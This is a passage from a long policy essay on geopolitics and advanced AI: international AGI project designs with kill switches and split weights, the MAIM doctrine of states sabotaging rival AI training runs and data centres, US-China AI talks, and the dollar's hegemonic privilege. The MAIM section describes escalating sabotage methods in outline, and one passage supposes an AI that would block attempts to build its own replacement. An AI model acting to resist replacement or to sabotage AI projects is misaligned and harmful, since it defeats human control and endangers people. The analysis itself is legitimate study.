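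Baruch estimated that a country which seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Punishment would have to be fast, so he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. He did not say whose forces would carry it out.

The hardest problem was the order of the steps, because each government wanted the other to give up its protection first. The United States would give up its bombs only after an adequate system of control was working, so other countries would have to accept the Authority's control over their mines and plants while the Americans were still armed. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* calls the American side of this bargain "a pinky promise". The Soviet Union wanted a ban on atomic weapons to come first. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the plan as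 a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November, Stalin agreed to add international inspection to the Soviet proposal, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto.

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported that the Soviet delegate still objected to losing the veto. The plan failed because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* recounts that the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the Authority Baruch had proposed.

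A better sequence of steps might not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet proposal, later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* concludes from this period that radical schemes for international control can attract broad support, but that this support may be tenuous and cynical. Governments could safely vote for Baruch's plan if they expected the Soviet Union to block it.

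### An international AI project

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is reason to doubt that a simple ban on advanced AI would last. It also makes a shared project more attractive, since the members would still get the technology.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite communications network. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. It held 60.1 percent of the votes at first, but important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so it had to get the support of at least some Europeans. The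 allies accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to renegotiate them, and a new agreement capped its share at 40 percent from 1973.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Votes would depend on shares in the project, as follows:

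| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that accept the limits on training | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The founders' shares add up to 67 percent, just over two-thirds, so a single dissenting ally could force the United States to seek votes outside the founding group.

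But this depends on who buys the last 23 percent of shares, because companies could own shares but not vote. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the vote, and would need nobody else's votes. The rule about six founders would then be the only check on the United States, and Forethought's draft treaty leaves that rule out.

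The founders would also share physical control. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would take two-thirds of the founders. Forethought intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI exists. They would make a seizure harder, but the project has to decrypt the weights to use the model. A government that occupied the data centres on its territory might copy the decrypted weights or disable the kill switches.

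The project would have no close competitor, so it could slow down at dangerous moments. Under set rules, countries that stayed out but did not train frontier models would get cheap, restricted use of the project's AI, a share of the profits, and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limits would lose all AI-related trade. That might deter a small country, but it would be a weak threat against China, which can build its own models. Forethought would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would refuse to found the project with China.

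Forethought acknowledges that its plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI", and says many of the details are likely to be wrong. It defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to accept any limits. It argues in *AGI and World Government* that the first AGI project might grow into a world government, so the initial terms should be temporary. The draft treaty requires a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner.

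Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because the United States gave up its majority. But the United States still needed other countries to build or allow ground stations for the satellites. After AGI, it might need its partners much less, and the renegotiation would come when they had the least to bargain with.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead proposes wide international shareholding in AI companies, and argues that this would be more practical if AGI is close. Such shareholding would spread the profits, but foreign shareholders would have little power to stop a company's home government from using the company's models as weapons.

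### Mutual sabotage

China might see Forethought's project as an American bid for dominance with allied investors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) classifies an international consortium as a variant of the "monopoly strategy" and argues that rivals would not wait quietly for any such strategy to succeed. If the leading state kept control of a superintelligence, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger, so rivals have reason to stop the project in either case.

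The three authors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each power threatens to sabotage its rivals' AI projects to deter them from seeking dominance. A power could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly use cyberweapons against a data centre's cooling or power supply. If those failed, it might bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Burying data centres could make construction take three to five times as long, and it would offer limited protection because insiders or hackers could still sabotage them.

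Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation, but argue that governments should make it safer by agreeing on what each level of attack means, building large data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects. They compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

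MAIM requires a state to detect a dangerous project in time. The proposal's main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier development, argues that there may be no clear moment when this begins. Each new model can do a little more of the research, and developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal acknowledges.

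Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how bad the attack would have to be. This answers the demand for precision well, but a state still has to know roughly what its rival is doing. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to allow them. MIRI calls this circular, because without inspections a state can't monitor a rival's project, and it can't credibly threaten a project it can't monitor.

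The next difficulty is attribution, or knowing who carried out an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford argues that MAIM is weaker here than nuclear deterrence, where an attack is a clear signal to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A state sabotages a project because it is dangerous, and developers who expect sabotage may be deterred even if they never learn who did it.

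That answers the objection about retaliation but creates a problem for the paper's account of escalation, in which small attacks can warn a rival to stop before larger ones become necessary. The paper recommends covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which hides the attack. But a developer who mistakes the sabotage for a software bug has not been warned and will probably start again.

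Critics at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that stops its programme is certain to lose it, while one that continues loses it only if the sabotage works. MIRI adds that sabotage may only cause delays. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects and both kept going. To persuade a rival to stop, a state might have to threaten much more than the rival's AI project, which brings it closer to war.

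Hendrycks and Khoja accept that such a conflict would be dangerous, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed warnings and inspections would at least reduce the chance of a panicked attack. Even a determined state would have to spend money protecting its data centres instead of improving its AI. Their argument gives more reason to avoid an open bid for dominance than to think the standoff would be stable.

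In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The numbers are guesses, but they show how MAIM can be plausible at every step and still be unlikely to work.

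MAIM also creates conflicting goals for security policy. Delaney notes that people who favour it might not want data centres to have the strongest possible cybersecurity, because cyberattacks would then fail and missiles might be the only option left. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect their models from terrorists. Developers would need defences that stop criminals and small groups but not Chinese or American intelligence agencies, and it is hard to see how a company could design them.

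If MAIM worked, the United States and China would jointly provide protection from domination, much like the small group of contributors that critics of hegemonic stability theory described. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect both to keep AI chips away from terrorists. Nobody would be responsible for giving poorer countries access to AI. A state that broke the understanding would face sabotage, and if that failed, its rivals would have to choose between submission and a wider war.

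Some analysts want stability without the threat of attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare to withstand a rival's advances, so that it has less reason to panic if it falls behind. Preparation is useful whether or not a rival cooperates, but it protects only the countries that can afford it.

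MIRI would instead act much earlier, by limiting chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres, both of which are easier to observe than an AI system's abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of a possible treaty, a plan for introducing it in stages, and ways to find and monitor existing chips. Such a treaty would give everyone more time, but it would delay some of AI's benefits.

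### What middle powers can bargain for

Countries such as Britain, Japan, Germany and South Korea have some influence over AI but could not easily match American or Chinese developers. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) found that Europe hosted only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and that its AI companies were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It concluded that even Europe's main strategic levers gave it limited influence.

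These countries might do better to seek guaranteed access to other countries' models. They could ask for the same prices and release dates as American customers, and comparable access for their armed forces. Such access could be very valuable, because a model needs factories, workers and local knowledge to produce most of its economic value, and many of these are outside the United States. A supplier can switch off a model that it hosts, so a stronger guarantee would let the customer run a copy in its own data centres. The supplier might refuse for fear that the model would be stolen.

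Forethought suggests that if the United States refused, middle powers could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI, supply China instead, or build a joint competitor modeled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Forethought wants them to form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States, and thinks governments that expected AGI soon might make threats that seem far-fetched today.

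Countries that hold out together for guaranteed access would find it hard to stay together. Suppose access is worth 4 to each of three countries, and American retaliation would do 6 units of harm in total, split equally among those that hold out. A country that held out alone would gain 4 and lose 6, so it would give in. If all three held out, each would lose 2 and come out 2 ahead. But the United States could offer one of them a private deal worth 3. The other two would then lose 3 each and be only 1 ahead, so a deal worth 2 would win over the second, and the last would give in for nothing.

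Similarly, the European Union, Japan and South Korea each made their own tariff deals with Trump in 2025. A coalition could discourage members from leaving by agreeing to share the losses from retaliation, or by denying its technology to those that left.

Middle powers could also demand a slowdown, which would protect them from accidents and give them time to catch up or negotiate. They would have to do this while the leading states still needed their chips and support. They would also have to put similar pressure on China, or they might slow down only the country they depend on for protection.

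If the leading state refused to slow down, other states could ask for limits on how its AI behaves. Delaney mentions the possibility of an American AI that would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a replacement without this rule. Such an AI could keep following the rule even after a change of president. But the United States would have to give up the power to remove the rule, for example by retraining the model, and foreign governments would have to verify that it had done so. Otherwise the rule would be little better than an ordinary promise.

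Under this strategy, the leading states would still supply most of the technology and protection. Middle powers would influence the terms, but countries that have nothing the leaders need would get little unless the coalition bargained for them too.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than any of these proposals would require. Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new restrictions (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and the United States announced a regular dialogue on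 AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on the need for basic limits and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened restrictions on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

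The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how this would work. The details matter a great deal because a human who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice is still involved in the decision.

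The incident channel is more concrete. It could keep a government from mistaking a rival's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, which would make any balance between them safer. However, a government that hides an accident risks little unless its rival finds out, and a truthful report might give the rival a reason to demand that the project stop. Governments will therefore be tempted to hide accidents, especially those the other side most needs to know about.

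## Who gains from hegemony: the dollar as a test

It is usually hard to measure what a hegemon gives other countries and what it takes from them, because benefits such as a prevented war have no market price. The dollar is an exception. Investors trade dollar assets every day, so economists can compare their returns with those on similar assets in other currencies and estimate the premium foreigners pay for the dollar assets.

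### Why one currency dominates

A currency, like a language, becomes more useful as more people use it. A bank that has Malaysian ringgit and needs Mexican pesos would struggle to find someone who wants the opposite trade, so it sells the ringgit for dollars and buys pesos with them. Gourinchas, Rey and Sauzet (2019), in *The International Monetary and Financial System*, report that the dollar was on one side of 87.6 percent of foreign-exchange trades in 2016. The euro came second with 31.3 percent.

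Each use of the dollar encourages others. Firms that sell goods for dollars find it convenient to borrow in dollars too, and central banks in their countries then keep dollar reserves in case local banks run short of dollars. Central banks want reserves that are safe and easy to sell quickly in large amounts, and US government bonds, known as Treasuries, suit them better than almost anything else.

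This demand lets the United States borrow at lower interest rates. The return that investors give up to hold dollar assets, which economists call the "convenience yield", is the United States' main hegemonic rent from the dollar. A rival can't easily undercut the dollar, because a new currency is of little use until many people have adopted it.

French officials were already complaining about this in the 1960s, when governments could still exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price. On 4 February 1965, President Charles de Gaulle objected that the United States could pay its foreign debts with dollars it issued itself, while other countries had to earn gold. Twelve days later his finance minister, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, called this an "exorbitant privilege".

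*Exorbitant Privilege and Exorbitant Duty* (Gourinchas and Rey, 2022) quotes de Gaulle's adviser Jacques Rueff on American trade deficits. When Americans bought more from France than they sold to it, they paid the difference in dollars. French exporters exchanged the dollars for francs at the Bank of France, which invested the dollars in the United States. Rueff compared this to a game of marbles in which the winners return their marbles to the losers after each round.

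Foreigners used the dollar even more after its link to gold ended in 1971, so they evidently gained something from using it. This counts against Rueff's view that the world had made a collective error in relying on the dollar.

### What foreigners pay

Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the privilege in *Dollar Erosion*. On a net basis, foreigners hold safe dollar assets, including Treasuries, bank deposits and highly rated corporate bonds, worth about 50 percent of US GDP. Foreigners accept a return about 2 percentage points lower than on comparable foreign assets, and so transfer about 1 percent of US GDP (2 percent of 50 percent) to American borrowers each year.

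The 2-point figure is the least certain part of this calculation. It is a model-based estimate of what investors will pay for safe dollar assets in general. Economists can directly observe the gap between one-year Treasuries and other rich countries' bonds converted into dollars, which has averaged only 0.22 points. Another estimate, 1.41 points, would reduce the annual transfer to about 0.7 percent of GDP.

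Jiang and colleagues also modelled what would happen if foreigners stopped wanting dollar assets for their safety and convenience. Americans would lose the annual transfer that now lets them buy more from abroad than they sell. Because they spend most of their income on American goods, demand for those goods would fall, and the dollar would lose 8.8 percent of its real value (its value adjusted for price differences between countries). American investors would also have to hold the bonds that foreigners no longer wanted, and they would demand a higher return, which would raise real interest rates by about 0.9 percentage points.

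The estimate for interest rates changes less with the model's assumptions than the estimate for the dollar does. If Americans respond more strongly to import prices than the main version of the model assumes, the dollar falls by only 5.1 percent. If output can also change, the dollar falls by 3.5 percent. All these figures compare two settled states of the world, so they leave out any panic during the transition between them.

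The best-known result is a wealth loss of $33 trillion, the present value of receiving 1.04 percent of GDP every year forever. Jiang and colleagues calculated it by dividing the annual payment by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. The privilege is worth 107 percent of GDP, or $33 trillion, if the gap is 0.97 points, as an investment firm's forecasts imply, but only 60 percent, or $18 trillion, if it is 1.73 points, as in data from 1947 to 2020. The higher figure reflects different assumptions about future returns and growth, not additional evidence about the dollar.

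Foreigners would not gain the $33 trillion that Americans lost. A central bank that gives up $2 a year on $100 of Treasuries may be paying a reasonable price to avoid a currency crisis, and its first $100 of reserves is probably worth more to it than its last. The annual 1 percent is therefore what foreigners pay, and they could benefit by more than that. But if another supplier would have provided the same safety for less, part of the payment reflects America's position rather than the cost of providing that safety.

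### The payout in a crisis

Gourinchas and Rey define the privilege more broadly, as the difference between what the United States earns on all its foreign assets and what it pays on everything foreigners own in America. In their account, the United States acts like a bank for the world, borrowing from foreigners who want safety and investing in riskier assets abroad, such as shares and whole companies.

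Suppose Americans own foreign shares worth $100 and owe foreigners $100 in bonds. In a normal year the shares earn $6 and the bonds cost $3, so Americans gain $3. In a crisis the shares fall to $70, but Americans still owe $100. The foreigners' bonds have kept their value while most other assets have fallen sharply. Gourinchas and Rey therefore compare the $3 to an insurance premium and the $30 loss to a payout. They call this payout the "exorbitant duty".

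Between the end of 2007 and early 2009, America's net foreign assets (what Americans own abroad minus what foreigners own in the United States) fell by $2.7 trillion, or about 20 percent of GDP. Gourinchas and Rey describe this as a transfer of wealth to the rest of the world. But an updated study, *Exorbitant Privilege and Exorbitant Duty* (Gourinchas, Rey and Andreolli 2025), attributes about $800 billion of the fall to the current account deficit. Americans were spending more abroad than they earned there, and they received something in return. The remaining $1.9 trillion, about 14 percent of GDP, came from changes in the value of existing assets and is a better measure of the transfer. The euro crisis brought another valuation loss of about 16 percent of GDP between late 2010 and mid-2012.

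These are large sums compared with an annual premium of around 1 percent of GDP. However, paper losses can shrink when share prices recover, and the average returns that Gourinchas and Rey report for 1952 to 2015 already include both crises. The United States still earned more than it paid over the whole period, which is normal for an insurer because it needs some reward for taking risks.

The comparison with insurance is limited because there was no contract, so a country's payout depended on what it happened to own. Gourinchas and Rey report that the largest gains in 2007–09 went to Britain, Russia, Brazil and emerging Asia, while the euro area and Switzerland lost wealth along with the United States. The crisis also started in the American mortgage market, so the United States should get less credit for the payouts than an insurer that had no part in causing the damage.

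The Federal Reserve may have increased the payout by accident. *The Dollar During the Global Recession*, published by the Boston Fed, found that the dollar rose when the Fed eased policy between late 2008 and mid-2012, although lower interest rates normally weaken a currency. Investors seem to have taken the easing as a sign that the economy was weaker than they had thought, and bought dollars for safety. An easing that lowered expected interest rates by 1 percentage point reduced America's net foreign assets by as much as 18 percent of GDP. Other countries gained from this, but their gain isn't evidence that Washington was trying to help them.

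Other economists, including Emmanuel Farhi and Matteo Maggiori, interpret the privilege as a monopoly rent that the United States can charge because it is the only supplier. Both interpretations could be partly right.

### The dispute over the excess return

Estimates of America's excess return differ because the official accounts don't add up. Changes in what Americans own abroad should equal their new investments plus gains or losses on old ones, but the accounts always leave an unexplained remainder, as they do for what foreigners own in America. Gourinchas and Rey got an excess return of 3.1 percent a year when they treated the remainders as unrecorded gains and losses, and 1.9 percent when they treated them as unrecorded investments. Their preferred estimate, which mixes the two methods, is about 2.5 percent.

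Companies may also report profits in whichever country taxes them least, which can make American subsidiaries abroad look more profitable than they are. When Gourinchas and Rey assumed that direct investments earned the same return in both directions, the excess return fell to about 1 percent, which they consider a lower bound. The 2025 update gives a range of 1.5 to 2.7 percent and asks whether the privilege is in long-term decline.

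Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri think America's privilege has already ended (*The End of Privilege*, 2025). America's net foreign assets had fallen to minus 60 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2023, mainly because American companies had become much more valuable and foreigners owned many of their shares. In a simple calculation in 2021, Atkeson and colleagues put foreigners' gain at about 45 percent of GDP, since the value of American companies had risen by 150 percent of GDP and foreigners held about 30 percent of the shares. Atkeson has since put the foreign share at about 40 percent, in the American Economic Association's *Understanding the US net foreign asset position* (2025).

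In an earlier version of the study, Atkeson and colleagues concluded that the rise in company values had been "quite negative" for a representative American household. They reasoned that much of the gain went to foreign shareholders. Part of the gain may also have come at the expense of American workers, whose share of corporate output had fallen.

This is good evidence that America no longer does so well on its investments as a whole, but it doesn't refute the calculation by Jiang and colleagues. Foreigners can earn high returns on American shares and still accept a low return on Treasuries. Their gains on shares are an ordinary reward for owning successful companies. Only the return they give up on Treasuries is a payment for what the hegemon supplies, so an estimate of hegemonic rent should concentrate on safe assets, where the sums are smaller and the evidence is still uncertain.

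### Who gets dollars in a panic

Foreign banks borrow and lend in dollars, but their own central banks can't create any. In a panic, they need what Kindleberger called a lender of last resort, and only the Fed can supply unlimited dollars. It supplies them to foreign central banks through swap lines. The Federal Reserve's *Central bank liquidity swaps* explains that a foreign central bank sells the Fed some of its own currency for dollars and agrees to buy it back later at the same exchange rate, with interest. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to local banks and bears the loss if they don't repay.

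During the 2007–09 crisis, the Fed opened dollar swap lines with 14 central banks. Ten were in rich economies: the euro area, Switzerland, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Denmark, Norway and Sweden. The other four were in Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore, and could each draw up to $30 billion. *Drawing the line* (Sahasrabuddhe, 2019) lists seven countries that asked and were turned down: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey.

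The Fed said it had considered factors such as how large an economy was, how well it was managed and how much American banks had at stake there. These criteria don't explain why it accepted Brazil and refused India. India's economy was worth over $1 trillion, and American banks had more at stake there than in Brazil. Sahasrabuddhe argues that the Fed favoured countries that were more open to foreign capital and, among emerging economies, influential ones that supported the American-led economic order.

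Only four emerging economies were on the list, so other explanations could fit equally well. But the Fed clearly had a lot of discretion, and the countries it refused had no right of appeal. The swaps probably still helped those countries by calming markets everywhere. In that sense containing the panic was a public good, even though direct access to dollars was a club good.

The group of central banks with access to the Fed's swap lines has changed little. The Fed later made its lines with Canada, Japan, Britain, Switzerland and the euro area permanent. When the pandemic caused another rush for dollars in March 2020, the Fed added nine temporary lines, all for central banks that had had access in the earlier crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*.

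Since 2025 the Trump administration has used dollar lending more openly as a reward. The Treasury, which has a separate fund for dollar lending, offered Argentina $20 billion while President Javier Milei, an ally of Trump, faced a currency crisis and a difficult legislative election. *Dollar swaps were once emergency lifelines for foreign powers* (Bove, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates then sought a swap line from the Fed. Its trade minister called this "an elite matter" and said it was not about a bailout.

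In August 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked the Fed to raise the $60 billion limit on what each foreign authority can borrow from FIMA, another of the Fed's lending programmes. Two days earlier, the Treasury had joined Japan in buying yen to support the currency, and Japan planned to borrow from FIMA to buy more. Money, Banking and Financial Markets' *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (2026) objects that a higher limit would give a foreign government short-term control over the Fed's balance sheet. For countries outside the favoured group, the more serious worry is that a central bank that lends to the administration's friends on request might also refuse to lend to the administration's opponents.

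### Sanctions and user fees

A government that holds dollars also depends on American permission to use them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it in Europe. Ukraine and its supporters would count this as a benefit of Western financial power. But other governments learned that their reserves might be unavailable in a war, when they would need them most. Switching to euros would not have protected Russia, because eurozone governments joined the sanctions.

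Stephen Miran, who chaired Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, counts this power as part of what America gains from the dollar. In a passage that Gourinchas and colleagues quote in their 2025 update, he weighs the "burden of an overvalued currency", which makes American exports less competitive, against the security benefits of "financial extraterritoriality", the power to enforce American policy through finance beyond America's borders.

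The burden is real but probably moderate. In the main version of the model by Jiang and colleagues, the dollar's special status lowers American exports by about 0.7 percent of GDP and raises imports by about 0.3 percent. Exporters and their workers bear much of this cost, while borrowers and people who buy imports benefit. The United States could compensate exporters from its own gains without charging foreigners more.

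Miran has instead suggested that foreign investors might pay a user fee on their Treasuries. Suppose they already give up $2 a year on each $100 of bonds, and the government adds a fee of $1. The United States then gains $3 on each $100 instead of $2, so its total gain rises unless foreigners cut their holdings by a third or more. This calculation leaves out the higher interest rates that would follow if they sold. Miran might welcome some selling, since it would weaken the dollar and help exporters.

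A fee would also make foreigners pay more for the same benefits. If most of them stayed with the dollar anyway, that would be a sign that they lacked a good alternative, and the United States could be tempted to raise the fee.

### The erosion of the dollar's premium

Foreigners have already become less willing to pay extra for Treasuries. Jiang and colleagues found that the convenience yield on ten-year Treasuries, measured against corporate bonds insured against default, fell from about 0.9 percentage points in 2023 to 0.2 at the end of 2025. The premium on one-year Treasuries over safe euro assets had turned negative by the summer of 2024, before Trump's re-election.

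Foreigners' share of US public debt has also fallen, from nearly 45 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in 2025. The model uses 39 percent for the end of 2016, so the size of the fall depends partly on the starting point. The fall began well before the 2022 sanctions, so they can't be the whole explanation. The United States has borrowed heavily, and investors may doubt its finances more than its foreign policy. Jiang and colleagues say that neither their model nor their data can identify the main cause.

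The market reaction to Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs in April 2025 is a bigger problem for the insurance theory. In earlier periods of financial turmoil, investors had usually bought Treasuries and pushed up their premium. This time the premium fell and the dollar weakened. This suggests that investors may not turn to the dollar when the source of their fear is American policy towards other countries, though one episode doesn't prove that the insurance has ended.

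Foreigners' share of safe private dollar debt has stayed between 10 and 15 percent, so they have moved away from US government bonds more than from the dollar itself. Companies that owe dollars still need them, whatever their governments think of the United States.

Other central banks offer partial alternatives. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker* counts 17 countries that have drawn on swap lines with China, 13 of them to strengthen their reserves. *ECB to review swap line framework over coming months* (Koroes, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank is reviewing its own lines, and quotes an official who said the bank was "well aware" of the link between such lines and wider use of the euro. These lines might help a country that trades heavily with China or Europe, but they mostly supply the lender's own currency, so they can't replace the Fed in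 a dollar shortage.

### What would settle the balance

The dollar has probably benefited both the United States and most other countries that use it, but those countries have not had equal terms. India earns the same return on a Treasury as Japan does, but Japan has a permanent swap line with the Fed and India was refused a swap line in 2008. A country without a swap line also has reason to hold more reserves, so it may pay more and get less protection. Averages for "the rest of the world" do not show this difference.

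A proper account would list, for each country, the returns it gave up in normal years, its gains or losses in each crisis, and the emergency dollars it could borrow. Gourinchas and Rey used country-level estimates for 2007–09, but a fair account needs several decades, including the years since 2022. Better records of cross-border investment would narrow the range of estimates for the excess return. A full record of the swap line requests the Fed refused, and its reasons, would help show how much politics influenced who got swap lines.

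It would still be hard to tell how much of the premium is fair payment for insurance and how much is monopoly rent. The best test would be the arrival of a rival asset as safe and easy to sell as Treasuries used to be. If the American premium then collapsed while Treasuries stayed as safe as ever, most of it would have been rent. The premium's fall since 2023 can't serve as that test, because investors may be paying less for Treasuries because they trust them less.

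## Good intentions and unchecked power: the record of overreach

Foreign investors who lose faith in American policy can sell their Treasuries, but a country that the United States has decided to invade must hope that someone stops the Americans or that they notice their own mistake. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr worried about this even while the Soviet Union still opposed the United States. *The Irony of American History* (Niebuhr, 1952) quotes a European statesman who was grateful for American protection but feared that "we would be too impotent to correct you when you are wrong". The statesman thought American idealism would prevent gross abuses of power but make Americans less able to correct themselves.

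Niebuhr thought one dominant state might hold the non-communist countries together better than several equal ones could, and he did not want the United States to give up its power. But he worried that good intentions don't prevent serious errors and can make them harder to notice.

### How a well-meaning hegemon goes wrong

One reason is that no rival punishes a hegemon's errors. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argued that the Soviet threat had kept American policy steady, and that without it policy could become "capricious". A hegemon without a rival can neglect a disaster as well as cause one. Waltz's example was Bosnia, where the United States did little about a genocidal war until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an election issue.

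But a rival does not protect every country. Waltz also recounts that the United States sent 23,000 troops to the Dominican Republic within a week to topple an elected leader, and undermined Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende. Both interventions took place during the Cold War, and fear of communism was a large part of the motive.

A second danger is that the hegemon's leaders hear mostly from people who agree with them. They choose their own advisers, and weak allies may not dare to object. Niebuhr called the result "bogus omniscience". He contrasted it with the dispute over rearming West Germany, in which the Americans moved too fast and European fears might have kept West Germany out of the common defence. Each side corrected the other, and they reached a tolerable compromise.

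A hegemon also tends to see more threats and take on more missions as its capacity grows. In *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, Jervis (2006) asked why the United States behaved like a revolutionary state after 2001, when it gained more than anyone from the existing order and so should have been cautious. He argued that a state with interests everywhere can be hurt by changes anywhere. When it secures one frontier, it finds another beyond it, as Rome did. Smaller dangers also look bigger once the large ones are gone. Jervis pointed out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed fewer people than American car accidents do in a month.

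Waltz similarly thought that dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. He cited the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, who examined 336 political systems and blamed imperial decay mainly on the misuse of concentrated power. Gurr's finding concerns how empires decline but doesn't show that they make worse decisions than other states.

The last mechanism is moral certainty. A government that is sure its cause is just has less reason to ask whether its plan will work, and can dismiss critics as cowardly or selfish. Niebuhr wrote that "a too confident sense of justice always leads to injustice", because nations understand their own interests better than other people's. "Always" is too strong, since confident reformers have sometimes been right. But such confidence is more dangerous in a hegemon than in a small state, because a hegemon can act without persuading anyone.

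### Iraq in 2003

President George W. Bush said the invasion of Iraq would disarm the country, free its people and protect the world. Jervis calls the reasoning preventive. On this view, Saddam Hussein would start programmes for weapons of mass destruction when he could, even if he had none yet. Bush also believed that the United States would be safe only in a world of democracies. Jervis thinks the administration sincerely held its broader beliefs, though it may have cynically exaggerated Saddam's links to al-Qaeda. If those beliefs were sincere, the war is a reasonable test of how much good intentions help.

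Many of Bush's officials had wanted to overthrow Saddam for years. Logos' *Benevolent Global Hegemony* finds that eleven of the eighteen people who signed a 1998 letter calling for his overthrow took posts under Bush. A think tank that Kristol had founded organised the letter. These officials did not control policy at first. In July 2001, Kristol and Kagan were so unhappy with the defence budget that they urged two of the most senior, Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, to resign in protest.

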